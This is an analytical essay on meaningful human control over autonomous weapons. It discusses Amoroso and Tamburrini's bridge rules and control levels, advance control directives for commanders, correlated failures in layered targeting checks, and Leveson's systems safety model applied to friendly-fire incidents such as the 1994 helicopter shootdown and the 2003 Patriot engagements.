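Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, argue that any uniform rule will be wrong for some weapons. They criticise the Dutch government's view that people exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Such control works for targets known in advance, but it does not restrain a loitering munition when the situation below it changes. A ban on all autonomy would go too far, because it would also cover defences such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, whose use against shells and missiles has caused little controversy.

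One compromise would let every weapon choose its targets as long as a person could override it. This suits some defensive weapons, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think that as offensive weapons get faster, people would no longer really be able to supervise them. They also say automation bias gets worse when a person's only task is to override decisions the machine has already made.

They start instead from what human control has to achieve, and give people three roles. As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. This role would remain necessary even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because machines make different ones. In tests designed to fool it, recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors few soldiers would make.

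A person serves as an *accountability attractor* by having enough control over the weapon for a court to hold someone criminally responsible if its actions are unlawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept that a state could make up for weaker criminal responsibility by paying for all the damage. Compensation repairs harm but does not declare that a particular person did wrong, as a criminal conviction does. On this view, even different forms of responsibility cannot replace one another.

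As a *moral agency enactor*, a person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The argument for this role, the most disputed of the three, rests on human dignity. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares a lethal robot to a lion, which does not disrespect its prey by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces a decision about someone's life to a check that the target is legitimate. But soldiers who fire artillery at a distant trench do not consider each person in it either, so the dignity argument may imply that much of ordinary warfare is wrong too. The other two roles support most of Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal without this argument.

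They propose "bridge rules" to turn the roles into requirements. Each rule has the form "if the weapon and its use have these properties, then people must have this level of control". The properties cover what the weapon does (attack or defence, people or objects), where it operates (especially whether civilians or friendly forces are present) and how it works. Under these rules, a weapon that loiters, uses machine learning or operates in a swarm requires more control. They adapted the five levels of control from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

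| Level | Division of work | Where the proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Attacks planned in advance, or attacks on people and crewed targets where there are no civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Defence against objects only |
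| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception. By contrast, the ICRC's 2021 proposal, as Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, would allow whatever it does not prohibit, subject to limits on use.

Under these rules, the ship's gun could operate at level 4, the munition over the town would need level 1 or 2, and the unlinked swarm would be illegal. Limits on area and time could move a weapon out of level 5 only if they were so tight that a person was in effect choosing the target. Firing several missiles at a particular line of tanks counts as level 1 even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but only marking out an area for Britain's Brimstone missile to search does not. An early Brimstone that could only search autonomously was incompatible with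 the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let crews select targets by laser.

The proposal is least convincing at level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that people must always fill all three roles, but a sailor with a few seconds can hardly be a fail-safe against a wrong shot. The real justification for the exception is that the gun targets objects, which helps only if it identifies them correctly. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied aircrew in 2003 were also defending against missiles. A strict reading of the rules might have prevented these deaths, because the rules require a sufficiently predictable environment as well as a defensive purpose. McCarthy (2013) reports in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy ones by 4,000 to 1.

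International agreement on exceptions also looks remote, because states could not even agree in November 2026 to "negotiate" an instrument. Until states agreed on exceptions, the default would keep even the ship's gun at level 1 or 2, where it would be almost useless. Meanwhile, a government could apply the bridge rules in its own weapon reviews.

### Can a commander fix the conditions in advance?

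Amoroso and Tamburrini would ban weapons that nobody can reach after launch. *Meaningful human command* proposes using some of them responsibly under an advance control directive, a commander's written limits on a weapon. The idea comes from the advance care directives that patients have signed since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would similarly make decisions while there was time to think, for weapons that later act too fast for people to follow or so slowly that people stop paying attention.

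Preparing the directive may be more valuable than the directive itself. Lawyers, engineers and other experts would work through simulated scenarios with the commander, slowing down a fast weapon and speeding up a slow one until people could follow its decisions. In operation, the weapon would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and take only the actions authorised for those scenarios. It would send its record once contact resumed.

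One objection is that circumstances change after launch, and medical evidence supports it. *Meaningful human command* acknowledges research showing that care directives often fail to improve important outcomes, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. Military plans have the same weakness. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

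The proposal's answer is that a machine can be restricted to a few functions and will not depart from the agreement. This addresses the risk of disobedience, but not the risk that the machine will follow outdated instructions. The comparison with medicine strengthens the objection, because doctors and relatives at the bedside can see when a patient's directive no longer fits, while nobody can make that check for a weapon that has lost contact.

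A directive should therefore state what cancels it. For example, it could expire after 20 minutes, or require the weapon to break off in fog or when it detects more vehicles than expected. These conditions work only for changes that somebody listed and the sensors can detect. A munition could not tell that an aid agency had taken over the lorries in the square. The method suits the proposal's less controversial examples, such as a torpedo sent to disable a ship, because they involve fewer surprises of this kind.

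A sound directive also depends on what the commander has been told. A patient's consent is invalid if her doctors misled her, and *Meaningful human command* applies the same reasoning to a commander who receives only some of the facts. By that standard, the Dutch officers at Hawija could not have signed a sound directive, because nobody had shown them the CIA's remark about the neighbourhood next to the target.

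### Why do layers fail together?

Layers can back one another up only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that before an attack, recognition software classifies the object, the software classifies it again during the approach, and an operator watches the weapon's video. If each of these three checks misses 10 per cent of wrong targets, and the misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

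Now suppose that half of each check's misses have one shared cause, such as a blurred image from the camera that all three use. In 5 per cent of cases, all three checks miss the error because of this cause. In the other 95 per cent, each check independently misses about 5.3 per cent of errors, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10 per cent. Together they miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 1 error in 20, which is 50 times as many as before.

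An army that noticed the problem might add a fourth check. How much this helps depends mainly on the source of the new check's information.

| Fourth check | Errors that all four miss |
|---|---|
| Misses 10 per cent, same camera and shared cause | About 1 in 20 |
| Misses 50 per cent, separate source | About 1 in 40 |
| Misses 10 per cent, separate source | About 1 in 200 |

A soldier near the target who notices only half of the errors is more useful than another good analyst watching the same video, because a blurred image can mislead both the analyst and the crew. The same cause can also affect more than one layer of control. The weapon's log stores the blurred image too, so investigators may see only what misled the crew.

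The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado lost several checks because the battery had no data link and the aircraft's identification equipment was faulty. McCarthy explains that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew had no outside picture of the air traffic and had not loaded one of the two identification codes that coalition aircraft used. They relied on the other code, and the Tornado did not reply to it.

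The Patriot's computer also treated that silence as one sign of an anti-radiation missile. The computer's classification and the Patriot crew's identification check therefore both depended partly on the same failed equipment, though they looked like separate pieces of evidence. Procedures for flying without identification equipment were another safeguard, but the Tornado's crew could not follow them because they did not know their equipment had failed.

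### What would Leveson's safety model add?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises risk calculations that treat the causes of an accident as independent. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* instead treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level of an organisation constrains the level below and needs feedback on whether the constraints hold. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a constraint to enforce, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate model of whatever it controls. This model is either a person's understanding of the situation or the data that software stores about it.

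Accidents most often happen when the controller's model does not match reality. The controller may then fail to act, act at the wrong time or do something unsafe. In other cases, the controller gives the right instruction but the level below does not follow it. Leveson emphasises in the *STPA Handbook* that an accident can occur even when every component works. The handbook describes a version of the method for finding such dangers during a system's development.

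*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines how two American F-15 fighters shot down two American helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. An identification code, radio contact, an airborne control aircraft, a visual check and a rule requiring a senior officer's approval should all have protected the helicopters.

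The helicopters were using the wrong code because their pilots did not know that the area had a separate one. Their radios were incompatible with the fighters' normal setting. The controllers no longer had the helicopters' symbol on their screens, and the fighter pilots had trained with ground-level photographs of helicopters. The lead fighter pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and did not wait for approval.

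Many of these failures had a common cause. The Army controlled the helicopters, the Air Force controlled the fighters, and the two chains of command met only near the top. A reorganisation in 1991 had abolished the post responsible for coordinating them without replacing it. The overall commander thought coordination was working because he attended briefings for F-16 pilots, which included the helicopters' flight schedules. But the F-16 squadron's leader had obtained those schedules on his own initiative, and the F-15 pilots never received them.

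An analyst using Verdiesen's framework could easily miss this problem, because rules of engagement, controllers and identification equipment all existed, so the relevant blocks would have looked full. An analyst using Leveson's method would ask who had to tell the F-15 pilots about the helicopters and how that person's superior would know that it had happened, and nobody had a good answer to either question.

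Asking the same questions could prevent the earlier error, in which an operator enters a drone's river boundary two kilometres too far south. An army using Leveson's method might give each constraint a controller and a feedback channel, as follows.

| Constraint | Controller | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No drone takes off without a checked boundary | A named official at the ministry | Regular reports of missing checks and boundary errors |
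| The boundary in the drone matches the commander's order | A second operator | The drone displays its stored boundary on a map beside the order |
| The drone stays north of its stored boundary | The navigation software | Positions from two independent sources |

The second operator would probably notice the mistake before take-off, so finding it would not depend on a post-flight inquiry. Verdiesen's blocks contain some feedback, but they do not require every constraint to have a named controller and a feedback channel. That requirement is the most useful thing to borrow for her framework.

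The evidence for Leveson's model is limited too. Leveson and colleagues were testing her own model, and McCarthy wrote his study of the Patriot as a thesis under her supervision. Each analysis came after the accident, when it is much easier to see which constraint was missing. Neither involved a weapon attacking without a human decision to fire, although the Patriot's automatic classification comes close.

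The model also has no equivalent of Bovens's forum. It is meant to explain why people acted as they did, and Leveson regards blame as an obstacle to safety. The helicopter case partly supports her view. The F-15 pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and the explanations they gave immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave investigators a week later. But without a forum that can impose consequences, a commander who knowingly ignored a constraint might only have to help improve the procedure. An army could hold a safety investigation whose interviews prosecutors cannot use, and a separate disciplinary inquiry that gathers its own evidence.
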